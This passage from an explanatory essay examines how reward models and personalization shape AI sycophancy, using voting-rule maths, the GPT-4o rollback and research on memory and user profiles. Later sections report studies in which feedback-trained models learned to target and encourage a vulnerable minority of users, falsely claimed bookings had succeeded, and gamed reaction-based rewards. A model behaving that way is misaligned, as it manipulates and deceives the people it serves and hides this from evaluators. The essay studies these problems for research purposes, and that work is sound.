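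The study could also easily have missed a real difference. Suppose sycophancy had an effect of 0.3 on the half of people who scored higher on some trait and 0.1 on the other half. With about 340 people in each condition, the standard error of the difference between those effects would be about 0.15, so the researchers would miss the difference more often than not.

None of these experiments tested reassurance seeking or rejection sensitivity, which are among the traits most likely to matter. The three-week study fixed the number of conversations at 12, but a person who seeks reassurance excessively might use a sycophantic assistant far more often. OpenAI notes that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group of users, and that its effects may not show up in averages across all users.

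The average fall of 0.2 standard deviations in social satisfaction could come from a fall of that size for everybody, or from a fall of a full standard deviation for one person in five and no change for the rest. In the second case, scores would also be about 8% more spread out among people with the sycophantic assistant than among those with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could check this, although groups of this size would give only a rough answer.

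## One reward for everyone

Developers who pool everyone's choices never explicitly decide how much weight to give Dana's wish for support relative to Ruth's wish for bluntness. The formula they use to train the reward model determines this, and it works like an 18th-century voting rule.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. For a set $A$ of candidate responses,

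$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y' \in A} P(y \succ y').$$

The sum includes $y$ itself, which counts as a tie (0.5). By the theorem, one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Training stops changing a response's score when its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins ends up with a higher score. Ernst Zermelo derived the same condition for tournaments in 1929, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats reward learning as a form of voting.

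Suppose the people who judge the birthday responses fall into two groups. The table shows each group's utilities, which measure how much its members value each response.

| Group | Share of people | V (takes the user's side) | B (acknowledges the hurt, raises the friend's side) | C (challenges the user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks V, B, C, like Dana | 55% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ranks B, C, V | 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

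If the developer compares only V and B, V wins with 55% of the choices and gets a reward 0.20 higher. Now the developer adds C. V beats C by 55 to 45, while everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are

$$BC(V) = \frac{0.50 + 0.55 + 0.55}{3} \approx 0.53, \qquad BC(B) = \frac{0.45 + 0.50 + 1}{3} = 0.65.$$

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and a majority still prefers V to B. When we solve for the rewards, B's is about 0.53 higher than V's. The reward model would predict that 63% of people choose B over V, when only 45% do.

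B has the higher mean utility in both cases, at 0.945 compared with 0.55 for V, because the 55% lose very little by getting B, while the 45% lose everything by getting V. Adding C therefore improved the result here, but adding a response can also make it worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options in which a majority prefers the option with the higher mean utility in every pair, yet the Borda count ranks an option with a mean utility of 2.8 above one with a mean utility of 6.

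The result also depends on how often each kind of response appears. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any way of sampling candidates, with opponents weighted by how often they appear. In the example, B beats V only if blunt replies like C make up more than 10% of the candidates. With nine slightly different versions of V, one B and one C, V would win. Such near-duplicates are common because language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, so a model that already takes users' sides could skew the comparisons towards responses that do the same.

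Many projects also simplify the data before training by keeping only the majority's verdict when several annotators judge the same pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many opponents they beat. V beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it would win even with C included.

Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank C above B even if everyone prefers B. Such agreement is rare, but the proof shows that pooling preferences can fail in ways that no ordinary voting rule would.

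### How training enlarges a small majority

A gap of 0.20 is small, and an assistant that took the user's side 55% of the time would at least reflect how people are divided. Training usually goes further. Shapira and colleagues analyse the usual objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the base model. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}.$$

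Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly reward affects the probabilities. The table shows how often the assistant would give V if V and B were the only options and V's reward were 0.20 higher than B's.

| Base model gives V | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 12% | 23% | 45% |
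| 50% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 90% of the time | 92% | 96% | 99% |

If the base model is equally likely to give either response, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 55 to 45 split and stronger training exaggerates it. Training changes the probabilities most in this case. If the base model almost never gave V, even a clear advantage in reward would raise the probability of V only slightly.

Training magnifies whatever the reward favours, which need not be V. With C among the comparisons, B has the higher reward. At $\beta = 5$, an assistant that initially gave all three responses equally often would give B 93% of the time. Adding one candidate to the data can therefore shift the trained assistant from mostly endorsing the user to mostly validating them without endorsement.

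Some developers skip the training, generate several responses, and show the one with the highest reward. With this method, called best-of-$N$, the size of the gap between rewards doesn't matter. If V scores even slightly higher than B and the model is equally likely to generate either, the best of four responses is V unless all four are B, so the user sees V about 94% of the time.

For real assistants, which can word an answer in countless ways, Shapira and colleagues give a general condition. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Training changes the rate of agreement by

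$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}.$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when the base model's agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than its corrections. Under weak training (small $\beta$), this happens when agreeing responses have a higher average reward. Under strong training (large $\beta$), rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 3 and the rest score 0. At $\beta = 1$ agreement increases, but at $\beta = 2$ the few high-scoring corrections reduce it.

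Shapira and colleagues then checked how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

As the theory predicts, choosing from more candidates in best-of-$N$ selection made answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

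The reward models were small by current standards, and the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response. They acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred the encouraging style of the agreeing responses rather than the agreement itself. The test also covered only questions with a correct answer, so it does not show whether reward models favour V over B to a similar extent, although the same mathematics would apply to that preference.

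### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval shaping a widely used assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

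OpenAI reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It could have encouraged someone like Dana to cut off a second friend.

Users' approval influenced the update at two stages. The first was training, when the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

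A small change in weights can reverse which response scores higher. Suppose the primary reward puts B 0.30 above V, while the reward from thumbs ratings puts V 1.0 above B. If the developer multiplies the second reward by 0.2 before adding it to the first, B stays ahead by 0.10. If the developer multiplies it by 0.5, V leads by 0.20, and strong training then turns that lead into a large majority of V responses. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

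OpenAI also relied on approval when it decided whether to release the model. The small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It went with the users' results and later described this as the wrong call. A developer who both trains and tests an assistant on approval is unlikely to notice that it has become too agreeable.

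The episode is weaker evidence against pooling than it may seem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to measure their effect. The primary reward was also shared by all users and had kept sycophancy down, so a shared reward doesn't have to produce flattery. OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", a limit that would apply even to a well-chosen shared reward.

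OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Under this rule, the company's judgement sometimes outweighs users' pooled preferences.

### Why a developer might still pool

With a pooled reward, the same assistant answers Dana, Imran and Ruth by the same standard. Anyone who tests that assistant learns roughly how it treats everyone. The developer also doesn't have to estimate users' self-esteem or attachment anxiety, which are sensitive information and hard to infer from their messages.

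A shared reward also gives an assistant less opportunity to exploit a person's weaknesses. If one user keeps returning because the assistant flatters them, a personal reward could learn to favor flattering that user more. A shared reward doesn't depend on who the user is, so it can learn to favor flattery only if flattery works on many people.

Individual users have little influence on a shared reward, but large groups can manipulate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the example with three responses, B wins when everyone is honest. If the 55% who like V best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.65 to 0.47 and V would win with 0.53. Ordinary users are unlikely to coordinate, though a group of paid raters or activists might.

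Pooling works well when disagreement is mild. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by mean utility if people's reactions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. The birthday responses violate this condition, since people disagree far more about V than about B.

Even then, the Borda count tends to favour a compromise. B wins the three-way comparison because everyone likes it fairly well, and B is also the response that separates validation from endorsement. Critics object that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones. For an assistant, this could mean vague sympathy that nobody dislikes, even when a clear answer would serve the user better.

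### What a pooled reward leaves out

Pooling treats people equally only if the data represent them equally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward learned from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect society's preferences. User clicks have a different bias, because heavy users supply more of them. If 5% of users each sent ten times as many messages as other users, and everyone rated the same share of answers, that 5% would provide about a third of all ratings. If many of them seek reassurance excessively, their relief at each answer would influence the reward far more than their numbers justify.

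An assistant may also suit people with minority preferences poorly in several ways at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who differs from most people on formality, detail and communication style, and so gets an assistant that suits them on none of the three. A person with an independent 30% chance of being in the minority on each would have a 66% chance of at least one mismatch. A person might like the assistant's sympathy but be annoyed by the length of its answers, so the developer could not tell from a poor overall rating what to change.

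Pooled choices also reveal little about how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students. These students slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, so most users have slightly less to read, but a few may miss out on money they need to afford college.

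More data of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose two populations are each split evenly between people who prefer B and people who prefer V. In the first, those who prefer B gain 3 units of utility from getting it instead of V, and the others lose 1. In the second, the gains are 1 and the losses 3. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but both produce the same comparison data. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can always recover mean utility from comparisons alone.

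This proof assumes that people always pick the response they value more, even when they barely care. Real people are less consistent when two options seem similar, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer one. Suppose each person in the birthday example chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities multiplied by 5. The 55% who value V at 1 and B at 0.9 would then pick V only 62% of the time, while the other group would almost always pick B. Only about 35% of all choices would go to V, so B would win even without C. Pooling may therefore reflect intensity more than the simplest examples suggest.

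These models also leave out harm, which is a more serious omission. Their utilities represent what people prefer when they choose, so if a response pleases Dana tonight but leads her to lose a friend next month, her preference still counts fully in its favour. A larger sample or a fairer voting rule would not add the missing information about harm.

### Reward models that record disagreement

One fix is Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which still trains on the pooled data but predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. One version outputs an average and a variance, and another outputs the probability of each of ten score levels. In the birthday example, an accurate model would show V's utility split between 0 and 1, and B's close to 1 for everybody. The data does not need to record who made each choice.

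A developer could then penalise responses that some people value very little. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by ranking each response on the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. The bottom 1% is 0 for V and 0.9 for B, so B ranks higher even when the developer compares only those two.

They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the other criterion, so that the reward model could not guess from the prompt which criterion applied. The method detected the hidden disagreement. In the version that predicts a variance, the conversation text explained 53% of the variation in scores when the labels were mixed, compared with 89% when all labels concerned helpfulness and 77% when all concerned harmlessness.

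Next, they tried 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking by the bottom of the distribution reduced this to 13.4% in the better version, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious ranking, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%, so estimating disagreement helped only when the ranking used it.

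*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* later showed that this method cannot determine both the average and the spread of the scores from comparisons alone, because multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. The paper adds two rough labels for each response, one for whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. Adding them improved results on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But the labels came from other AI models, so the estimated disagreement may partly reflect how those models label quality.

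An average and a variance may also hide separate clusters of ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analysed datasets in which several people rated the same responses and found that the ratings often formed such clusters. V's utilities of 0 and 1 are an extreme case, since no user has the average utility of 0.55. The paper's reward model can represent several clusters, and it predicted several more often for responses on which people disagreed more.

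Caution about disagreement has a drawback for validation in particular. People may disagree about V because it flatters, but they may also disagree about an accurate warning that some don't want to hear. A developer who penalised every divisive response could train an assistant to avoid telling anyone they have made a mistake. The jailbreak experiment doesn't test for this, because the cautious answer there was also the right one.

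### Better samples and other voting rules

Developers could also change whose choices they collect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing annotators who reflect the diversity of the assistant's users, and publishing each annotator's choices separately instead of only the totals. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that a trained model's behavior depends on the annotators' demographics and on how developers handle disagreements among them.

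A representative sample gives each group the right weight but doesn't change the voting rule. Even if the 55% and 45% in the birthday example matched the population exactly, V would still win the two-way comparison. Developers usually balance samples by characteristics such as age, sex and country. A sample that matched the population on all three might still include too few people who are highly sensitive to rejection.

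*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training formulas for voting rules other than the Borda count, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the birthday responses, assuming that people always pick the response they value more.

| Rule | What it looks for | Winner of V and B | Winner of V, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
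| Borda count | The highest average chance of winning | V | B |
| Copeland | The most victories by majority | V | V |
| Nash learning | The policy that does best against its toughest rival | V | V |
| Mean utility | The highest average value | B | B |
| Worst-off group | The highest value for the group that gets least | B | B |

Nash learning trains the assistant directly on people's preferences between responses, without a reward score. It has the strongest theoretical support of the rules that need only pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that its worst-case loss of welfare (average utility) is as small as any such rule can achieve. When people choose very consistently, the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

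But it always gives V in the example. The proof assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, while the table assumes that each person always makes the same choice. If people chose with the moderate inconsistency described above, every rule in the table would pick B. The best rule for validation therefore depends on how reliably people's choices reflect their weak preferences, which developers could measure by asking people the same question twice.

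To optimize for mean utility or for the worst-off group, a developer needs to know how strong people's preferences are, which a single choice from each person does not show. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. The developer would need to know that the same person made both choices, but nothing else about that person.

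Another approach is to train several reward models that together reproduce the observed disagreement. An assistant could then show a user more than one answer, or pick one of the models at random. Picking at random would preserve variety across the population, but it would sometimes give V to people who dislike it and B to people who wanted V. Showing two answers seems better for the birthday message, provided the user reads both.

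### Who bears the cost

If the pooled reward leans towards endorsement, the most obvious losers are people who want to hear the other side. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose an assistant, and giving everyone the most popular one would have disappointed about 45% of them. But disappointment doesn't always mean harm, since someone like Ruth may find an agreeable assistant irritating and ignore what it says.

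The people most at risk from a pooled reward may well be in the majority whose preferences it matches. Dana gets the response she prefers, believes it and acts on it, and she could lose a friend as a result. People who repeatedly seek reassurance can also be harmed by getting the response they prefer. A preference-based measure would count both cases as successes.

A pooled reward that favored B instead would serve most people reasonably well, but different users would be worse off than with a more supportive answer. Those who are sensitive to rejection might read B as criticism, and those with nobody else to talk to might miss the support most.

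Researchers have measured very little of this. The experiments on sycophantic assistants did not test the traits that might identify these users. No published trial appears to have compared the wellbeing of people whose assistant was trained on pooled choices with that of people whose assistant was trained another way.

OpenAI's accounts of the April update also contain no figures on how users fared. Among 500 million weekly users, a problem that seriously affected one in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people. An A/B test that measured average approval among a small share of users would almost certainly miss it.

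## Fitting the reward to each user

A pooled reward ranks V, B and C the same way for everyone who sends the birthday message. A personalized reward can rank V first for Dana and C first for Ruth. A developer can build one by training a reward model that takes information about the user as an extra input. An easier option is to leave the reward model unchanged and put that information in the assistant's prompt.

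### Learning a reward from a few choices

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describes each user by a short list of numbers, the user vector $z$. One network, the encoder, reads several of a user's past comparisons and estimates $z$, along with how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model then scores each response using $z$ as well as the text:

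$$P(V \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(V,z) - r(B,z))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward that also depends on the user. In training, the encoder sees some of a user's choices and the reward model predicts others by the same user. Training adjusts both networks to improve these predictions, while a penalty keeps the vectors from moving too far from a standard distribution. The numbers in $z$ have no predefined meaning. For a new user, the encoder estimates the vector from answers to perhaps two to eight survey questions, without retraining.

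Comparisons do not determine the scale of a reward, so Dana's rewards might run from 0 to 100 and Ruth's from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to train one assistant on both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to another, which amounts to a Borda count for one person.

The researchers tested the method on artificial users, some of whom always chose the more helpful response and others the more honest one. A pooled reward model built on Llama 2 predicted 47% of the choices, no better than chance, while the personalized one predicted 76%. The personalized model still did better when a quarter of the new users' survey answers were wrong. However, the test favoured the personalized model because they had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed.

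The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when each user supplies little data, the reward model can learn to ignore $z$ and revert to one reward for everyone. To check for this, they reverse every choice a user made and run the encoder again. This opposite user should get a roughly opposite vector, but a collapsed encoder gives both users the same one. They reduced the problem by training the encoder to produce opposite vectors for opposite users.

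A more recent method learns how to adapt to users quickly. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) write user $i$'s reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

One function might favour sympathy and another bluntness, although the learned functions need not be this easy to interpret. Every user starts with the same weights. The method adjusts these slightly to fit a few of the user's choices, then tests them on the user's other choices. Training changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the adjusted weights predict those other choices as well as possible, and it counts more heavily the users whose choices are hard to predict.

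Cai and colleagues used real people's choices, including those of 1,287 participants in the PRISM dataset. On PRISM, a pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly and variational preference learning predicted 64.3%. The new method reached 64.9%, or 65.3% when built on a newer base model. Its gain over pooling was slightly larger on a dataset of 40 people's choices between summaries, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.6% and training used at most 100 comparisons per person.

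Accuracy for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest scores was only about 38%, but this may be mostly noise. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still score about 38% by chance.

Other tests also suggest that personal preferences are hard to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best general-purpose model picked the response that suited a particular user less than 76% of the time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained small reward models to judge personalized responses, but the models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the difficulty comes from relying on the judgment of people other than the user.

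### What three choices reveal

Suppose 30% of users want validation. They pick the validating response in 70% of comparisons, and everyone else picks it in 45%. Dana picks it three times in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants validation is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.70^3}{0.30 \times 0.70^3 + 0.70 \times 0.45^3} \approx 0.62.$$

The estimated probability that a user wants validation rises from 0.30 to 0.40 after one pick, 0.51 after two and 0.62 after three. A system that started giving users more validation after three picks would be wrong about 38% of them.

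It would also begin to influence the evidence it learns from. If the assistant now shows Dana two validating responses, she will pick a validating one whatever she wants, so her choice is not evidence of her preference. A system that still counts each pick as before would raise its estimate to 0.86 after three more. Developers can avoid this mistake by sometimes showing her two responses that differ in how validating they are, and having the system learn only from those comparisons.

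Dana's preference may also change. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking to relationship-seeking models increased people's interest in future AI companionship, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Warmth is different from validation, but if receiving validation similarly made Dana want more of it, a wrong guess that she wants validation would become true. For someone who seeks reassurance excessively, the relief after each answer could also strengthen the wish for validation.

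### Profiles, memories and settings

Many assistants personalize their responses without changing the reward. A memory system extracts short notes from past conversations, such as "Dana feels that her friends take her for granted", and later adds the ones that seem relevant to the prompt. A profile similarly summarizes the whole person. The assistant's training determines how it uses this information, so an assistant that learned to please people in general can use it to please each user in particular.

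Settings let users decide for themselves. Kirk and colleagues note that major providers let people choose a tone, such as warm and friendly or professional and robotic. With a setting, nobody has to guess at the user's psychology, and the user can see and change it. Still, someone who chose a warm tone to make recipes more fun might not want it to affect advice about their marriage.

### Personalization and agreement

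In the largest of these experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, each message written to draw unwarranted agreement from an assistant. They varied the context the model saw before the message. The contexts included a one-paragraph profile of that person, a profile of someone else, and a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows how each context changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

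| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| Their profile, then a long conversation with them | +3.53 |
| Their profile, then long technical questions and answers | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical questions and answers only | −1.45 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |

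The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Its average effect was almost the same whether the user's claim was highly or moderately consequential. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase seems to come from information that fits the message rather than from the mere presence of a profile.

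These people and their messages were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and each student sent an average of 90 queries. They then gave five models the students' conversations, or memory profiles made from them, and asked for advice on conflicts that other people had described on Reddit. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not say that the Reddit poster had done anything wrong.

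Memory profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable after the full conversations but not after the profiles, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some models became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student.

The students' profiles raised agreement even though they presumably had little to do with the Reddit conflicts, whereas the mismatched profiles in the other experiment hardly raised it. The experiments used different models and measures, which may explain the difference. A model might also become more agreeable after any friendly history, but give less weight to a profile that clashes with the message.

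Stored beliefs can have a much larger effect. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question with a right answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's in 5.7% of cases when it could see the whole earlier conversation. When it saw only a memory system's notes, it switched in 18.1% to 41.2% of cases, depending on the system.

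The main cause seems to be that the notes keep the user's claim but drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the worst system for GPT-5.2, whether the assistant had challenged or supported the claim made hardly any difference, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole exchange, substantially reduced the problem.

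In Dana's case, a memory system might store "Dana's friend doesn't care about her" and leave out the assistant's reply that she could not know this. A month later, the assistant would treat her suspicion as background information. *PersistBench* (2026) extends the definition of memory-induced sycophancy to traits that a system has inferred, so a guess that Dana needs support could distort answers in the same way.

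The harm from memory therefore comes partly from poor design, and developers can reduce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding user profiles when a task calls for correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant chooses correctly when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it.

### Learning whom to flatter

An assistant can learn to treat users differently even if nobody tries to personalize it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The models learned to encourage these users within a few rounds of training.

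The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The model learned to recognise those users from background information in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not call them gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety data barely reduced it, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set, but made the models look better on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, however, once conversations in which the model falsely claimed that a booking had succeeded were removed, the model began to talk users out of the trip.

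A shared reward protects a vulnerable minority only if the assistant cannot identify its members, which weakens one argument for pooling. If a conversation or memory reveals who they are, the assistant can score higher by giving them different answers. Feedback from paid annotators protects the minority better than feedback from users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

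The simulated users were much cruder than real ones, and the models were small by current standards. The clearest later evidence from real users comes from Han and colleagues at Meta, who rewarded a model for the heart reactions it was predicted to receive. As they increased the weight on predicted hearts, the model's helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the weight was too high, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect more hearts. So a model can learn to game a reward based on real clicks, but Han and colleagues did not set out to test whether the model singled out vulnerable users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities. No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 training experiment with real users.

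### The case for personalizing

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that many disagreements between users are legitimate differences in what helps them, and that averaging treats these differences as noise. Personalization would serve people whose preferences are unusual and respect users' right to decide how an assistant speaks to them. The paper calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses.

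The argument from autonomy is strong for matters such as length or technical detail, since Ruth loses nothing if Dana gets longer answers. It is weaker for endorsement, which can affect people who never use the assistant, such as the friend Dana has cut off. It also supports letting users pick a setting more than letting their vectors drift towards flattery after a few clicks, because only picking a setting is a decision by the user.

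The case for fitting the reward to each user's wish for validation also depends on assuming that this wish is stable, that users' choices reveal it, and that people are better off when they get validation.

Scores for rejection sensitivity are fairly stable, but we don't know whether users' choices of validating responses are too. According to the paper itself, preferences shift with urgency, expertise and emotional state. If a method with one vector per user learned from Dana's choices during a bad week, the model could still be comforting her later, when she asks for criticism of a job application. Developers could estimate separate preferences for different situations, but then they would have even less data for each.

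Each choice provides only a little information about whether a user wants validation. With the 70% and 45% rates above, a user who does want it would have to make about 24 comparisons, on average, before the estimate rose from 30% to 90%. The PRISM participants had about six conversations each, which may be why personalization improved predictions so little. A choice also doesn't show the reason for it. Dana may pick V only because she misread B as criticism.

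The assumption that users who want validation benefit from getting it has the least support. Researchers have not estimated how extra validation affects the people who choose it, and it may harm those who seek reassurance excessively.

### Same substance, different tone

A developer could personalize how an assistant speaks but not what it concludes. For the birthday message, it might write:

| User | Response |
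|---|---|
| Dana | "Being forgotten hurts, and it makes sense that you're upset. You don't know yet why your friend forgot, though, so I'd ask them before treating the friendship as over." |
| Ruth | "You ended a friendship without knowing why your friend forgot. Ask them." |

Both users learn that they are missing a fact and get the same advice. Dana also gets validation, and neither gets endorsement.

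To train this, a developer could add a shared score for substance to a personal score for style, but then style can outweigh substance. If V scores 1 point lower than B on substance and 2 points higher on Dana's style, V gets the higher total. A safer method would first reject responses that fail the shared standard, then use the personal score only to choose among the rest. This resembles the paper's proposal of "bounded personalization", which keeps some constraints the same for everyone.

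In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, validation and one-sided facts had different effects, which suggests that tone and substance can be separated. But training may not keep them separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work showing that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer would need to check that the warm and blunt versions give the same advice, and that users understand it the same way.

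Tone can also have its own effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated relationship-seeking models 14 points closer to a friend than relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Moderately relationship-seeking models had the strongest effects on attachment, and the median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

A developer could also fit the reward to users' considered preferences. The assistant could ask Dana, on an ordinary day, how she would like it to respond when she is upset about a friend. A month after giving her advice, it could ask whether the advice had helped, and the developer could give that answer more weight than her rating on the night. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of relationship-seeking models faded over a month, which supports waiting. But what people say they want in general often differs from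 what they choose, and the developer would still have to decide which to follow.

### Inferred traits and privacy

To personalize validation, a system has to estimate how much each user wants reassurance, which is intimate information. A user who would never tell a company that they fear abandonment may reveal it through the responses they choose. A vector that predicts a wish for reassurance may also predict depression or anxiety, even if no developer intended it to. Whoever holds that vector could use it to sell things to people when they are most suggestible.

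Jain and colleagues had models guess students' political views from two weeks of ordinary conversation. Of the students, 71% rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate, and 45% rated Claude Sonnet 4's that way. When a model guessed well, its explanations of political topics moved closer to the student's views.

Psychological traits may be harder to infer, since attachment anxiety shows only weakly in users' wording. Inaccurate inferences still raise a privacy problem, because a system may act on a false guess that the user never sees. People also tell assistants a lot about themselves. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and relationship-seeking models raised that rating slightly.

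The methods differ in how well users can check them. Users can read a written profile that says "needs a lot of support" and delete it, if the company lets them, but they couldn't interpret a list of numbers. A setting is the best of these options for privacy because it reveals only what the user chose to state.

### What is known about wellbeing

The most direct evidence comes from another part of Kirk and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned participants to an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations or one that could not. Participants noticed, rating the first AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100 and the second's at 33. But after four weeks, access to past conversations had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health, or to how much they liked the AI, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100.

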